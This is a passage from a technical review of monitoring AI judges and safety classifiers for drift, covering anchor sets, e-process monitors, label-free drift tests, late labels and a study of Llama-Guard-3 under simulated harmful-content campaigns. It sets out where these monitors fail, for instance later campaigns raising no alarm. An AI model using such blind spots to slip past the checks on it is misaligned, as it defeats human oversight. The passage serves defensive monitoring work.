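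The order threshold is probably too sensitive because it doesn't allow for chance. If the new version were identical to the old one, all three correlations would be about equal, and the one between versions might be the lowest about a third of the time. An operator could instead swap the version labels at random within each item, repeat this many times, and see how often the correlation between versions is as low as the one observed. Leaving out the question would not solve this, because every calibration that Zhang and Yang tried on Gemma made the old scores a worse guide to the new ones.

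The choice of anchors matters more than their number. About 24 were enough for judges that still worked, if the set deliberately included both sound and flawed proposals. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors without that rule, 62% of the draws couldn't measure separation. Separation also didn't reliably detect Mistral's collapse, since it fell below 0.30 in only about half of the resampled anchor sets. The share of scores on a single value was a much clearer sign of the collapse.

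### Edits to the prompt

An operator can cause the same problems by editing a prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper, includes both a system change and a judge change. When a prompt implied the required output format instead of stating it, the number of outputs that broke the format rose from 8 to 34 out of 48. The mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10, which reflected a real decline in the outputs.

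In the other comparison, three successive versions of the judge scored the same eight stored outputs. The mean score was 0 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. The first version judged that all eight outputs broke the format, and the later two judged that none did. Eight outputs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that changing the judge can reverse a conclusion. The paper recommends fixing prompt and judge versions, and never pooling scores from different judge versions.

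### When the incoming cases change

Kleinkop and colleagues studied loss of fit using conversations between shoppers and chatbots that people had scored from 1 to 5. They gave judges streams of 500 conversation turns and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after item 214. The judge models stayed the same, but software rewrote their prompts at six scheduled points, using the human scores received so far. The last rewrite before the change came at item 163 and the next at item 265, so each judge scored the first new cases with a prompt written for the old ones.

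The table shows one type of stream and a method that rewrites only the scoring rubric. The error is the average gap between the judge and human scores, and the unrevised prompt is the one each judge started with.

| Period | Error, GPT-5.4-nano | Compared with the unrevised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.37 | 58% better |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% worse |
| After the next rewrite | 0.69 | 11% better |
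| After the last rewrite | 0.52 | 25% better |

These figures imply that the unrevised prompt's error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 when the cases changed. So the new cases were easier for the original prompt, and the loss of fit came from tuning the judge closely to the old ones. Kleinkop and colleagues also suspect overspecialisation, though they say their experiments don't prove it. Other rewriting methods lost less fit. One that only chose new examples for the prompt kept a Gemma 4 judge's error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout.

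Rewriting the prompt whenever recent errors were high worked better than the fixed schedule in most of the settings tested. The best setting used the latest 20 human scores and cut the rubric method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. But the experiment supplied a correct human score immediately after every item. An operator who reviews 300 of 50,000 answers would wait much longer to collect enough evidence.

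Each rewrite also changes the judge, so an operator who repairs a loss of fit this way can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones.

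## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A stricter judge and a worse chatbot can lower the average score by the same amount. To tell them apart, the operator needs a measurement that only one of them can affect. The operator can get one from an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items with stored human labels that the current judge rescores at intervals. Zhang and Yang used anchors for a single audit before a planned switch of judge. Li has the judge rescore them continuously, so the operator can also catch an unannounced switch.

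| What changed | Scores on new answers | Judge's scores on the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot got worse | Fall | Stay the same |
| The judge got stricter | Fall | Fall |
| Both | Fall | Fall |
| The chatbot got worse and the judge more lenient | May stay the same | Rise |

In the last row, a chart of new scores alone might show nothing.

The anchors are old answers that the chatbot doesn't regenerate, so a change in the chatbot can't affect their scores as long as the judge scores each anchor on its own. If the judge's prompt also contains recent answers for comparison, a worse chatbot could change the anchor scores. The judge also needs to score anchors with the same prompt, settings and endpoint as live answers, or a change in the judge could affect only one of the two sets of scores.

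### Two monitors

Li's pipeline has two judges, and the anchors check the strong one, whose scores serve as the reference.

1. A cheap judge scores every item on several qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. The strong judge scores a random sample of the same items.
3. A main monitor uses the strong scores to correct the cheap ones, and looks for a fall in quality.
4. At regular intervals, for instance after every fifth item, the strong judge also scores one anchor drawn at random.
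5. An anchor monitor looks for a change in the gap between the strong judge and the human labels.
6. A rule turns the times of the two monitors' first alarms into a verdict of "none", "system" or "judge".

Both monitors use e-processes, in which a bettor's wealth grows as evidence of a change accumulates. The main monitor runs a separate bet for each combination of topic and quality. Each bet's null hypothesis is that the average strong score is no more than 0.05 below its original level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Six topics and five qualities make 30 bets, so each must reach a wealth of 300 to raise an alarm if the overall false-alarm risk is to be 10%.

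The separate bets matter when only one topic gets worse. Li simulated a mild fall in the helpfulness of creative writing that the cheap judge couldn't detect. A monitor that pooled the topics missed the fall in every run, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. A monitor with separate bets missed it in about 28% of runs at the same sampling rate.

For the anchors, Li rescales the gap to lie between 0 and 1:

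g = (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

The baseline g₀ is the average of *g* over the whole anchor set before monitoring starts. One bettor bets that the judge has become stricter, and another that it has become more lenient. After each anchor, their wealth is multiplied by

- 1 + λ(g₀ − g) for the bet on a stricter judge
- 1 + λ(g − g₀) for the bet on a more lenient one

The stake λ may depend on earlier anchors but not on the current one. Suppose the judge originally agreed with people on average, so g₀ is 0.5. If it now gives 0.50 to an anchor that people scored 0.75, *g* is 0.375. With λ at 1, the first bettor's wealth grows by 12.5% and the second's shrinks by 12.5%. If the judge hasn't changed, the multipliers average 1. There are ten bets, one for each direction on each of the five qualities, and each raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100.

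The bets compare the gap with its own baseline, so a judge that was always stricter than people doesn't cause an alarm. The operator could detect a change without human labels by comparing the judge's new scores with its old scores on the same anchors. The labels show whether the new scores are closer to human judgement or further from it.

### The guard window

Suppose the strong judge becomes stricter. Its lower scores on new answers also enter the main monitor, which may raise an alarm before the anchor monitor does. Li's rule therefore waits for a *guard window* of *W* items before it attributes a main alarm to the system:

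- The verdict is "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm.
- It is "judge" if the anchor monitor raises an alarm and the main monitor either never does or did so at most *W* items earlier.
- It is "system" if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor hasn't done so by the end of the window.

If only the chatbot changes, a "judge" verdict requires a false alarm on the anchors, so the probability of that verdict is at most 10% in Li's settings, however wide the window is. The proofs don't guarantee that a judge change won't be attributed to the system, although Li claims this in the conclusion. They show only that this mistake happens when the main alarm comes more than *W* items before the anchor alarm. How often that happens depends on the size of the change and how much data each monitor gets.

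A "judge" verdict also doesn't rule out a change in the chatbot. The rule is designed to return "judge" when both the judge and the chatbot have changed, because the main monitor's scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. The operator can check whether the chatbot changed too by having the new judge score stored answers from before and after the alarm. The same judge scores both groups, so any difference comes from the answers. The operator should also restart both monitors with new baselines. Otherwise, under the rule as written, an anchor alarm in March would still cause a chatbot failure in June to be reported as "judge".

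### The experiments

Li used two datasets with human ratings, each with 1,498 items. HelpSteer2 contains assistant responses rated on five qualities, and TL;DR contains summaries rated on four. The cheap judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li ran each condition 60 times. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change occurred at item 300. In the main configuration, the strong judge scored 30% of the items and rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

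To test a real model change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave scores up to 0.07 higher on average. The anchor monitor raised an alarm in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 50 of 60 TL;DR runs, with median delays of 498 and 555 items. Li reports 97% detection for HelpSteer2 in another table, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. No run ended in a "system" verdict, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge raised them.

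In a harder test, Li gave the same model a stricter prompt, which told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 qualities, and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. The table shows how many runs wrongly ended in a "system" verdict.

| Guard window, items | HelpSteer2, judge changed | HelpSteer2, both changed | HelpSteer2, total | TL;DR, total |
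|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 | 8 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 | 3 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

There were fewer mistakes on TL;DR because the judge's scores fell further, so the anchor monitor raised its alarm after a median of 205 items instead of 370. The totals slightly overstate the problem, because a "system" verdict is half right when both the judge and the system have changed. Widening the window didn't change the results when only the chatbot had changed, but it delays every "system" verdict. For the operator with 50,000 answers a week, 300 items is about an hour of traffic.

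The main monitor missed many real failures regardless of the window. When only the chatbot had changed, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

These results cover two judge changes, each sampled many times. All the runs on a dataset draw from the same stored scores, so 60 detections out of 60 show that item order hardly mattered, but not how often the method would detect other model changes.

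### Why the anchors need enough data

With too few anchor scores, the method gives the wrong answer most of the time. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and cut the anchors to 50, rescoring one after every twentieth item. The anchor monitor's median delay on HelpSteer2 rose from 120 items to 420, and the main monitor usually raised its alarm about 300 items before the anchor monitor did. When only the judge had changed, the method wrongly reported a system change in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With the full anchor budget and the same 50-item guard window, it made this error in 0 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 on TL;DR.

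A more sensitive main monitor makes wrong "system" verdicts more common. Under the strict prompt on HelpSteer2, with an anchor after every fifth item and a 50-item window, their share rose from 7% to 33% as the strong judge's sampling rate rose from 10% to 30%. The operator therefore has to collect more anchor scores as the sampling rate increases, or lengthen the window.

Rescoring anchors more often clearly speeds up detection. With 200 anchors throughout, the median delay under the strict prompt fell from 830 items to 430 when Li rescored an anchor after every fifth item instead of every twentieth. Li claims that a larger anchor set also speeds up detection, but the judge scores one anchor at a time regardless of the set's size, so enlarging the set alone adds no observations. A larger set mainly makes the anchors more representative.

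An operator could avoid most of this problem by rescoring the whole anchor set whenever the main monitor raises an alarm. At Li's prices, 200 strong-judge calls cost about 31 cents. Comparing each anchor's new score with its old one keeps differences between anchors from obscuring a change in the judge. When Li changed the model, 64% of HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores stayed the same and the average rose by 0.064. If the other scores moved by one step of 0.25, the standard error of the average change on 200 anchors would be about 0.01, so one pass would detect the change almost every time. Li didn't test this approach. The operator would also still need to rescore the anchors regularly to catch a more lenient judge, because higher scores never trigger the main monitor.

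### Comparison with other detectors

Li gave the same anchor scores to two conventional detectors. The first repeated a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every observation, which Li calls the industry default without citing evidence of how common it is. The second was a Page–Hinkley test with a threshold set on 60 separate unchanged streams to give a 10% false-alarm rate. Each cell in the table gives HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second.

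| | Repeated z-test | Calibrated Page–Hinkley | Anchor e-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged streams with a false alarm | 75% / 67% | 8% / 3% | 3% / 3% |
| New model detected | 73% / 83% | 8% / 40% | 97% / 83% |
| Strict prompt detected | 73% / 83% | 65% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Median delay, strict prompt, in items | 138 / 72 | 530 / 248 | 370 / 205 |

The z-test was fast only because it raised alarms so readily. In 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 10 of the 60 TL;DR runs, its alarm came before the change. The Page–Hinkley result is more informative because that test also kept false alarms rare but still missed most of the smaller changes. Page–Hinkley is only one classical detector, though, and Li ran it with one set of settings and didn't try ADWIN or a CUSUM tuned to the size of the change.

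### Cost and evidence-triggered sampling

If the cheap judge scores *L* items at an eighth of the strong judge's price, and the strong judge scores *S* of them, the cost relative to using the strong judge on everything is

0.125 + S/L

In the main configuration, the anchor calls add another 0.20, so the total should be about 0.125 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.625. Li reports about 0.64. Using few strong scores and an anchor after every twentieth item reduces the total to 0.21, but this configuration misses most chatbot failures.

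For the operator with 50,000 answers a week, using the strong judge on every answer costs $78, the main configuration costs about $50, and the cheap one costs about $16. Both savings are small in dollar terms. Sampling matters more when the strong judge is much more expensive or traffic is much heavier.

The cheap configuration uses a sampling rate that rises with the evidence. If π₀ is the minimum rate, the strong judge scores the next item with probability

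π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × (wealth ÷ alarm threshold)

where the last bracket can't exceed 1. The wealth comes only from earlier items, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Suppose the minimum rate is 10% and the threshold is 300. At a wealth of 3 the rate is still only 10.9%, at 30 it is 19%, and at 150 it is 55%. Wealth grows by multiplication, so a bettor who has reached 30 has already completed about 60% of the growth needed for an alarm. The extra sampling therefore arrives late.

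The results for the mild fall in helpfulness reflect this. The costs here leave out the anchors.

| Strong-judge sampling | Failures missed | Median delay when detected, items | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 10% | 53% | 706 | 0.28 |
| Fixed at 20% | 50% | about 660 | 0.33 |
| Fixed at 30% | 28% | about 585 | 0.43 |
| Every item | 2% | 327 | 1.00 |

The rising sampling rate costs slightly less than a fixed 20% rate and detects about as many failures, which Li describes as a tie. The rising rate did better than two rules that choose items by the cheap judge's score. One detected the failures only by sending so many items to the strong judge that the cost reached about 0.88. The other never raised its sampling rate, because the cheap judge overrated the answers. When the cheap judge can't recognise a failure, its scores are a poor guide to which items the operator should check.

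### Changes that anchors miss

**New kinds of items.** Suppose customers start asking about medication, and the judge marks down careful answers because they include warnings. The average score falls while the anchor scores stay the same, so the verdict is "system", although neither the chatbot nor the judge has changed. A "system" verdict therefore means only that no judge change showed up in the anchor scores in time. To rule out the possibility that the judge is scoring the new items badly, people have to label some of them.

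The anchor monitor tracks the average gap, which can stay the same even when the judge reorders the items. In Li's data, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008 with the new model, but 30% of the individual scores changed. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which Li didn't measure. To catch reordering, the operator has to compare old and new scores anchor by anchor and allow for the noise floor.

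Reordering also limits what the operator can repair after concluding that the judge changed. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors and applied it to other proposals. The conversion slightly widened the average gap between the two Qwen versions and greatly widened the one between the two Gemma versions. Fitting the line on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals usually removed over three quarters of the average gap for Qwen, but even 80 were usually too few for Gemma. A line fitted on all 220 proposals in their larger pool explained less than 8% of the gap's variation across proposals.

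The anchor monitor pools all topics, so it is slow to detect a change in only one. If the judge becomes stricter only on coding answers, and these make up a sixth of the anchors, the average score shifts by a sixth as much as it would if the judge became equally strict on every topic. The evidence per anchor grows roughly with the square of the shift, so detection takes about 36 times as many anchor scores.

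A similar problem arises when violations are rare. In the running example, 200 randomly chosen anchors would include only about seven violations. If the judge's miss rate rose from 14% to 41%, which would triple the false-pass rate, the judge would miss about three of the seven instead of one. With 100 violations among the anchors, it would miss 41 instead of 14. An operator worried about false passes should therefore deliberately include many violations among the anchors.

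If the policy becomes stricter but the judge and the stored labels stay the same, the anchor gap doesn't change. If the operator then updates the judge's prompt to match the new policy, the anchor monitor raises an alarm because the judge no longer agrees with the old labels. The alarm is correct, since the judge did change, but the growing gap makes an improvement look like a decline. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The operator should also relabel them whenever the policy changes, and then calculate a new baseline.

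**Long stable periods.** In Li's experiments, the change always came after 300 items. Li sets the stake from the average of all earlier gaps, so after a long stable period the stake is small and grows slowly. By a rough calculation, if the strict prompt had arrived after 30,000 items, the anchor monitor would have needed 2,500 to 3,000 items, instead of 370, to detect it on HelpSteer2. The main monitor would probably slow down too, and nobody has tested which would raise its alarm first.

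Small errors in the baseline also matter more when monitoring runs for a long time. Li's simulations reuse stored scores, so an unchanged judge gives each anchor the same score every time, but a real judge's scores vary between runs. If they vary by about 0.1, a baseline from one pass over 200 anchors will typically be off by 0.007. An operator that rescores 10,000 anchors a week could accumulate enough evidence of even this small difference to cause a false alarm within a few weeks. Averaging several baseline passes reduces the error. The operator could also allow a small tolerance, such as the 0.05 in Li's main monitor.

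### Control specimens in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories have a similar problem when a patient's result changes, because either the patient or the instrument may have changed. They check the instrument with *control specimens*, stabilised samples with known target values. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) describes how staff measure these every day and plot the results on a control chart. A change in the patients can't affect the control results, just as a change in the chatbot can't affect the anchor results.

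Staff commonly read these charts with the *Westgard rules*, which James Westgard and colleagues published in 1981. Westgard explains in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* that rejecting a run whenever any control falls outside two standard deviations would reject about 9% of good runs with two controls and almost 18% with four. The original procedure uses that limit only as a warning to check stricter rules. Most of these resemble the Western Electric rules, but one rejects a run if a control is more than two standard deviations above its mean and another is more than two below. That pattern suggests the measurements have become more erratic, which an average can hide. An operator could look for the same pattern in a judge's anchor scores.

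After a confirmed failure, the laboratory stops reporting results, fixes the instrument and works out which earlier results were wrong. According to Gruber and colleagues, staff commonly retest stored patient samples in batches of ten, moving backwards in time until a whole batch needs no correction. An operator can find out when a judge changed in the same way, by rescoring stored answers and comparing the new scores with the original ones.

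Controls work only if they respond to a change in the instrument as patient samples do, a property that laboratories call *commutability*. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at a hospital in Nanjing where the controls did not respond this way. A technician had switched to a new batch of reagent for measuring creatinine, a marker of kidney function, without checking it first. The two controls changed by no more than 1% and passed the Westgard rules, but staff became suspicious because some results didn't match the patients' symptoms. When the laboratory tested 20 patients' samples with both batches, the new one gave results 34% higher on average. The median for 360 patients that day was 102 micromoles per litre, compared with daily medians of 61 to 70 over the previous month.

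Li's rule would have returned "system" here, meaning that the patients had become sicker. The staff had good reason to doubt that, because a hospital's patients rarely change so much overnight. A chatbot can change that much overnight if its developers release a new version, so the operator should compare the time of an alarm with the chatbot's release records.

Cases like the one in Nanjing are common. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2011) compared controls with patient samples in 1,483 cases where a laboratory had changed its reagent. In 40.9% of them, the controls shifted by a significantly different amount from the patient samples.

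Anchors for a judge can fail in the same way if they differ from live answers. They may come from an older chatbot with a different style, or from a public dataset that a newer judge has seen in training. In Zhang and Yang's test, the newer Qwen model recognised 29% of the research proposals and the older one 12%. The gap between the two versions' scores was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals. Those proposals were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause. An operator can reduce the risk by drawing anchors from its own unpublished traffic and replacing some of them regularly. Laboratories typically measure a new batch of control material on ten different days to set its first baseline, and an operator can likewise have the judge score new anchors alongside the old ones for a while before relying on them.

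## Detecting drift when reference labels are few, late or missing

Anchors can show that a judge has changed, but not whether an unchanged judge handles this week's answers correctly. Checking this requires fresh reference labels, and the operator in the running example gets only 300 a week. But it has the judge's verdicts on all 50,000 answers almost immediately, so it could look for drift in those instead.

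### Signals that need no labels

| Signal | Example of a change it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Features of the questions and answers, such as topic, language or length | A new group of customers starts using the chatbot |
| The distribution of the judge's scores | The judge becomes stricter, or the chatbot produces more obvious violations |
| The judge's confidence | Answers become harder to classify |
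| Disagreement between two judges | One judge changes, or both meet unfamiliar answers |

To decide whether a signal has changed, the operator compares the current week with a reference period. A *two-sample test* checks whether chance could explain the difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of items at or below each value in the two periods and uses the largest gap. A *divergence measure* gives the size of the difference instead. One of these is the population stability index, which sorts items into groups and adds up, over all groups,

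(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial companies typically treat an index above 0.2 as a significant shift, although this threshold has little theory behind it.

Consider three possible changes to the operator's passed answers:

- Delivery questions rise from 10% to 30% of the passed answers. The judge's false-pass rate on them is average.
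- Medication answers, which have a false-pass rate of 5%, rise from 5% to 15% of the passed answers.
- A regulator lowers the safe dose of a common medicine. The old dose appears in 1% of passed answers, which used to be acceptable and are now violations. The questions and answers stay the same.

| Change | New false-pass rate | Largest gap | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| More delivery questions | 0.5% (no change) | 20 points | 0.27 |
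| More medication answers | 0.97% | 10 points | 0.12 |
| Lower safe dose | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |

With 47,500 passed answers in each week, the two-sample test signals at a gap of about 0.9 percentage points, so it signals for both delivery and medication and doesn't show which one matters. The stability index does worse, because it exceeds 0.2 only for the harmless change. Neither method detects the new dose limit, which does the most damage.

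No better statistic would solve this. If *x* is an item and *y* is the right verdict on it, then

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The new dose limit changes only the second factor. Every unlabelled signal depends only on the items and how the judges respond to them, and neither has changed, so the probability of an alarm is the same as in a normal week. Adding a second judge that also relies on the old dose limit doesn't help.

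Some tools estimate the error rate from the judge's confidence. If a judge gives each passed answer an accurate probability of being a violation, the average of those probabilities is the false-pass rate. But in this example, the average would stay at 0.5% while the true rate tripled. Solozobov warns that such estimates usually make a model look better than it is after this kind of change.

### Tests of label-free monitoring

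In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) deliberately produced such a change. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They built a simulator of the survey and gradually weakened one link in it, so that people whose mental health interfered with their work became less likely to seek treatment. The distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

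The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below the study's minimum of 0.70 once the link had lost about 35% of its strength (95% interval 21% to 44%, from 50 repeats). Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the most influential inputs found nothing, and neither did a monitor that checked whether the features still varied together in the usual way.

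A third monitor, which used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, raised alerts in nine of the first 15 comparisons. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these to sampling noise, which must be right because the simulator didn't change the inputs. The monitor also used the largest divergence among 22 features, which made false alerts more likely. But a company with real data wouldn't know that the inputs were unchanged. The first alert also came when the link had lost only 5% of its strength and precision was still 0.78, so the alerts didn't track the damage.

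Solozobov found the same limit in about 590,000 card transactions, with labels withheld for 30 to 180 days. A combination of unlabelled signals detected every change that affected the inputs but none that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, state this limit at the outset and aim only to detect changes in the inputs. They describe their method as process control, although it makes one comparison between two windows and doesn't run a chart. It works as follows:

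1. Split the model's training data, a later reference window and the new window into the same number of batches.
2. Measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch, and from the same training batch to a new batch.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average.

The reference distances are necessary because even two samples from the same source are some distance apart. Batching also takes far less computation than the usual alternative, which shuffles the data many times and recalculates the distance each time. For one common distance measure, 50 batches of 100 items need roughly 50,000 times fewer operations than 1,000 shuffles of the full windows.

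The method assumes an abrupt change, independent batches, windows of equal size and enough batches for the t-test to be accurate. Tan and colleagues tested these settings on simulated data with 100 normally distributed features, and recommend that each batch contain one to two times as many items as there are batches. Chatbot traffic violates the independence assumption if answers from one conversation end up in different batches. Repeating the test weekly also lets false alarms accumulate.

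### When labels arrive late

Human reviewers can label an answer the same day, but sometimes the correct label depends on what happens later. Solozobov notes that card companies often learn of fraud only after days or weeks, when the customer reports it, and that hospitals may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right.

A control chart still works with late labels, but the delay adds to its detection time. The table uses the operator's CUSUM, which takes 2.5 weeks on average to detect a tripled false-pass rate. A tripled rate lets through 475 extra violations a week.

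| Labels arrive after | Average weeks to a signal | Extra violations by then |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| A week | 3.5 | 1,700 |
| A month | 6.8 | 3,200 |
| A year | 54.5 | 25,900 |

When labels arrive a month late, more than half of the time taken to detect drift is spent waiting for them, so faster labels would help more than a more sensitive chart. When labels arrive a year late, the chart is only useful for finding out what went wrong.

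Late labels can also make recent weeks look too good. Suppose the operator counts complaints about false passes, and only half of them arrive within a week of the answer. The latest week will always appear about half as bad as it turns out to be. The operator can avoid this by comparing weeks at the same age, for instance by counting only complaints that arrive within seven days of the answer.

### Looking for local drift

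A random sample is slow to find a problem that affects only one kind of item. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) presents PASS, a method that divides a small labelling budget between two tasks. PASS is for models that predict a number, and it uses the *residual*, the gap between the prediction and the true value.

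PASS uses part of its label budget where the model has already done badly. It picks an earlier item with probability proportional to the item's squared residual, then requests labels for nearby points. An item with a residual of 4 is therefore sixteen times as likely to be picked as one with a residual of 1. PASS uses the rest of the budget to explore. It divides the input space into cells, proposes cells at random and is more likely to accept one that has gone a long time without a label, so it never abandons a cell permanently.

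PASS then plots the new residuals on EWMA charts, which give recent results more weight. One chart tracks the average of the few largest residuals, because averaging all of them would dilute a local problem. Another tracks the logarithm of their variance, which rises when only some of the labelled points come from an area that has changed.

Pyeon and colleagues tested PASS on four mathematical functions with two to eight inputs. They shifted the true values in 1% of the input space and requested 20 labels at each step. Both PASS and random sampling averaged 200 steps between false alarms. PASS detected the sudden shifts 39% sooner on average, but small shifts remained hard to find. With a fifth of the labels used for exploration, PASS took about 18 steps (360 labels) to detect a shift of three noise standard deviations in the two-input function, and about 120 steps (2,400 labels) to detect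 a shift of one standard deviation.

PASS was also applied to UK electricity prices, with a model based on data from 2020. It used 8 of the 48 half-hourly prices each day and signalled a change around 9 March 2022, at about the same time as a chart of all 48 prices. Random sampling of 8 prices missed that change and signalled only in August. The PASS samples also showed that the model was failing mostly between 16:00 and 17:00. The demonstration is useful, but it covers a single price history, and another random sample might have done better.

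This method gets less information from a pass-or-fail judge, because each verdict is either right or wrong. Reviewers find only 1.5 false passes a week in the running example, and the method can't concentrate reviews on a problem area until they have found at least one there. The operator can help early on by grouping answers by topic and having reviewers check more answers from topics with known problems.

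Suppose the false-pass rate on medication answers jumps from 5% to 25%, which triples the overall rate. A random sample of 300 answers contains about 15 on medication, and the expected number of false passes among them rises from 0.75 to 3.75. If the operator instead uses 150 of the 300 reviews for medication answers, the expected number rises from 7.5 to 37.5, and the operator would notice the change within a week.

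### Safety classifiers under simulated attack

An operator can also use unlabelled signals to decide when to obtain labels. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested this approach in August on Llama-Guard-3, a model that classifies chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe. GPT-5-Nano supplied the reference verdicts by applying a written policy.

They trained two small models to read the classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict is correct. One model handles exchanges the classifier passed and the other handles exchanges it blocked, because a wrong pass and a wrong block are different mistakes. Their monitor keeps two counts, one of verdicts whose estimated probability is below 95% and one of those below 50%, and runs a form of CUSUM on each. It needs no new labels until it raises an alarm.

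Each test stream began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000 items, the share from one new category of harm rose steadily from zero to 30%. Sandoval and Topcu tested ten categories, with ten runs each, and set the monitor to allow a false alarm in up to 30% of clean streams of the same length.

| | New monitor | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
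| Median share of campaign items at the first alarm | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| Clean streams with a false alarm | 14 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The new monitor raised its alarm after a median of about 420 campaign items. The comparison doesn't show that it is better than the much simpler Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The new monitor was slightly faster but also gave false alarms, and a lower threshold would have made the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test faster too. An operator with 50,000 answers a week would get about one false alarm every two weeks from the new monitor. A third monitor, which tracked the share of low-confidence verdicts, raised an alarm on all 90 clean streams because that share had risen from 6.1% to 7.3% for harmless reasons.

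These results are consistent with the limit on label-free detection. The campaigns brought in new kinds of content, so the inputs changed along with the error rate.

After an alarm, an audit used 300 labels to update the two small models and another 300 to test the result. The update passed if, compared with before the campaign, the share of violations caught fell by no more than five percentage points and the share of safe exchanges wrongly blocked rose by no more than five. If it failed, the audit grew by 300 labels at a time, up to 1,200. An update passed in 79 of 100 episodes, and the median number of labels used across all 100 was 600.

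"Repaired" overstates the improvement in some of these cases. Only 44 of the 79 updates caught more violations than the version they replaced, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The test was also noisy. With 300 labels, the standard error on the share of violations caught was three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance. In one episode that had failed every audit, an updated version passed when Sandoval and Topcu tested it on 2,820 items.

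The method also requires access to the classifier's internal state, which a commercial judge behind an API normally doesn't provide. With only the confidence score, the correction caught 10% of the violations that Llama-Guard-3 had missed, compared with 35% using the internal state. Llama-Guard-3 had passed many of these violations with high confidence, so the score did little to identify them.

### Why some labels must stay random

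Sandoval and Topcu also ran several campaigns in a row on the same system. After each repair, they added the campaign's content to the monitor's baseline for normal traffic. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign then triggered no alarm. Audits followed only from alarms, so nobody could tell whether that campaign had done harm. A steady random sample would have provided some labels even without an alarm.

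Measuring the overall error rate also requires labels on randomly chosen answers. If the operator reviews 150 medication answers and 150 passed answers chosen at random, and nothing has changed, it should expect about 8 false passes in 300, or 2.75%, although the true rate is 0.5%. Weighting corrects this if the operator picks answers at random within each topic. Weighting can't correct an estimate from the points PASS chooses, because PASS picks them for their residuals or for how long a cell has gone without a label.

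Moving labels away from the random sample also slows the CUSUM. If the false-pass rate triples for a reason unrelated to medication, the CUSUM takes about five weeks to detect the increase with 150 random reviews a week.

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use changes in the inputs and in the model's confidence to help decide how many labels to buy, but they choose at random which items to label, either across the whole recent window or within fixed groups. The system uses the labels to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate, and it stops relying on the model's predictions whenever that bound exceeds the tolerance. The proof that the bound is valid depends on the random selection. An operator using this approach should also set a minimum number of labels, because a change like the new dose limit would not affect any of the signals measured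 without labels.

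## The assumptions and what happens when they fail

The stated risks of a sampling plan or control chart hold only under certain conditions, and an operator can violate most of these conditions without noticing. In the running example, reviewers check 300 of the 47,500 answers that the judge passes each week. The false-pass rate is 0.5%, the operator tolerates 1%, and the p-chart signals at six false passes.

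### Independent answers

Reviewers may find it easier to read whole conversations than single answers. But if they read 30 conversations of ten answers each, they learn less than from 300 separate answers, because a chatbot that gives bad advice once tends to repeat it. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Leslie Kish's *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as

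design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of answers per conversation and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts in the same conversation. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 300 reviews are worth about 107.

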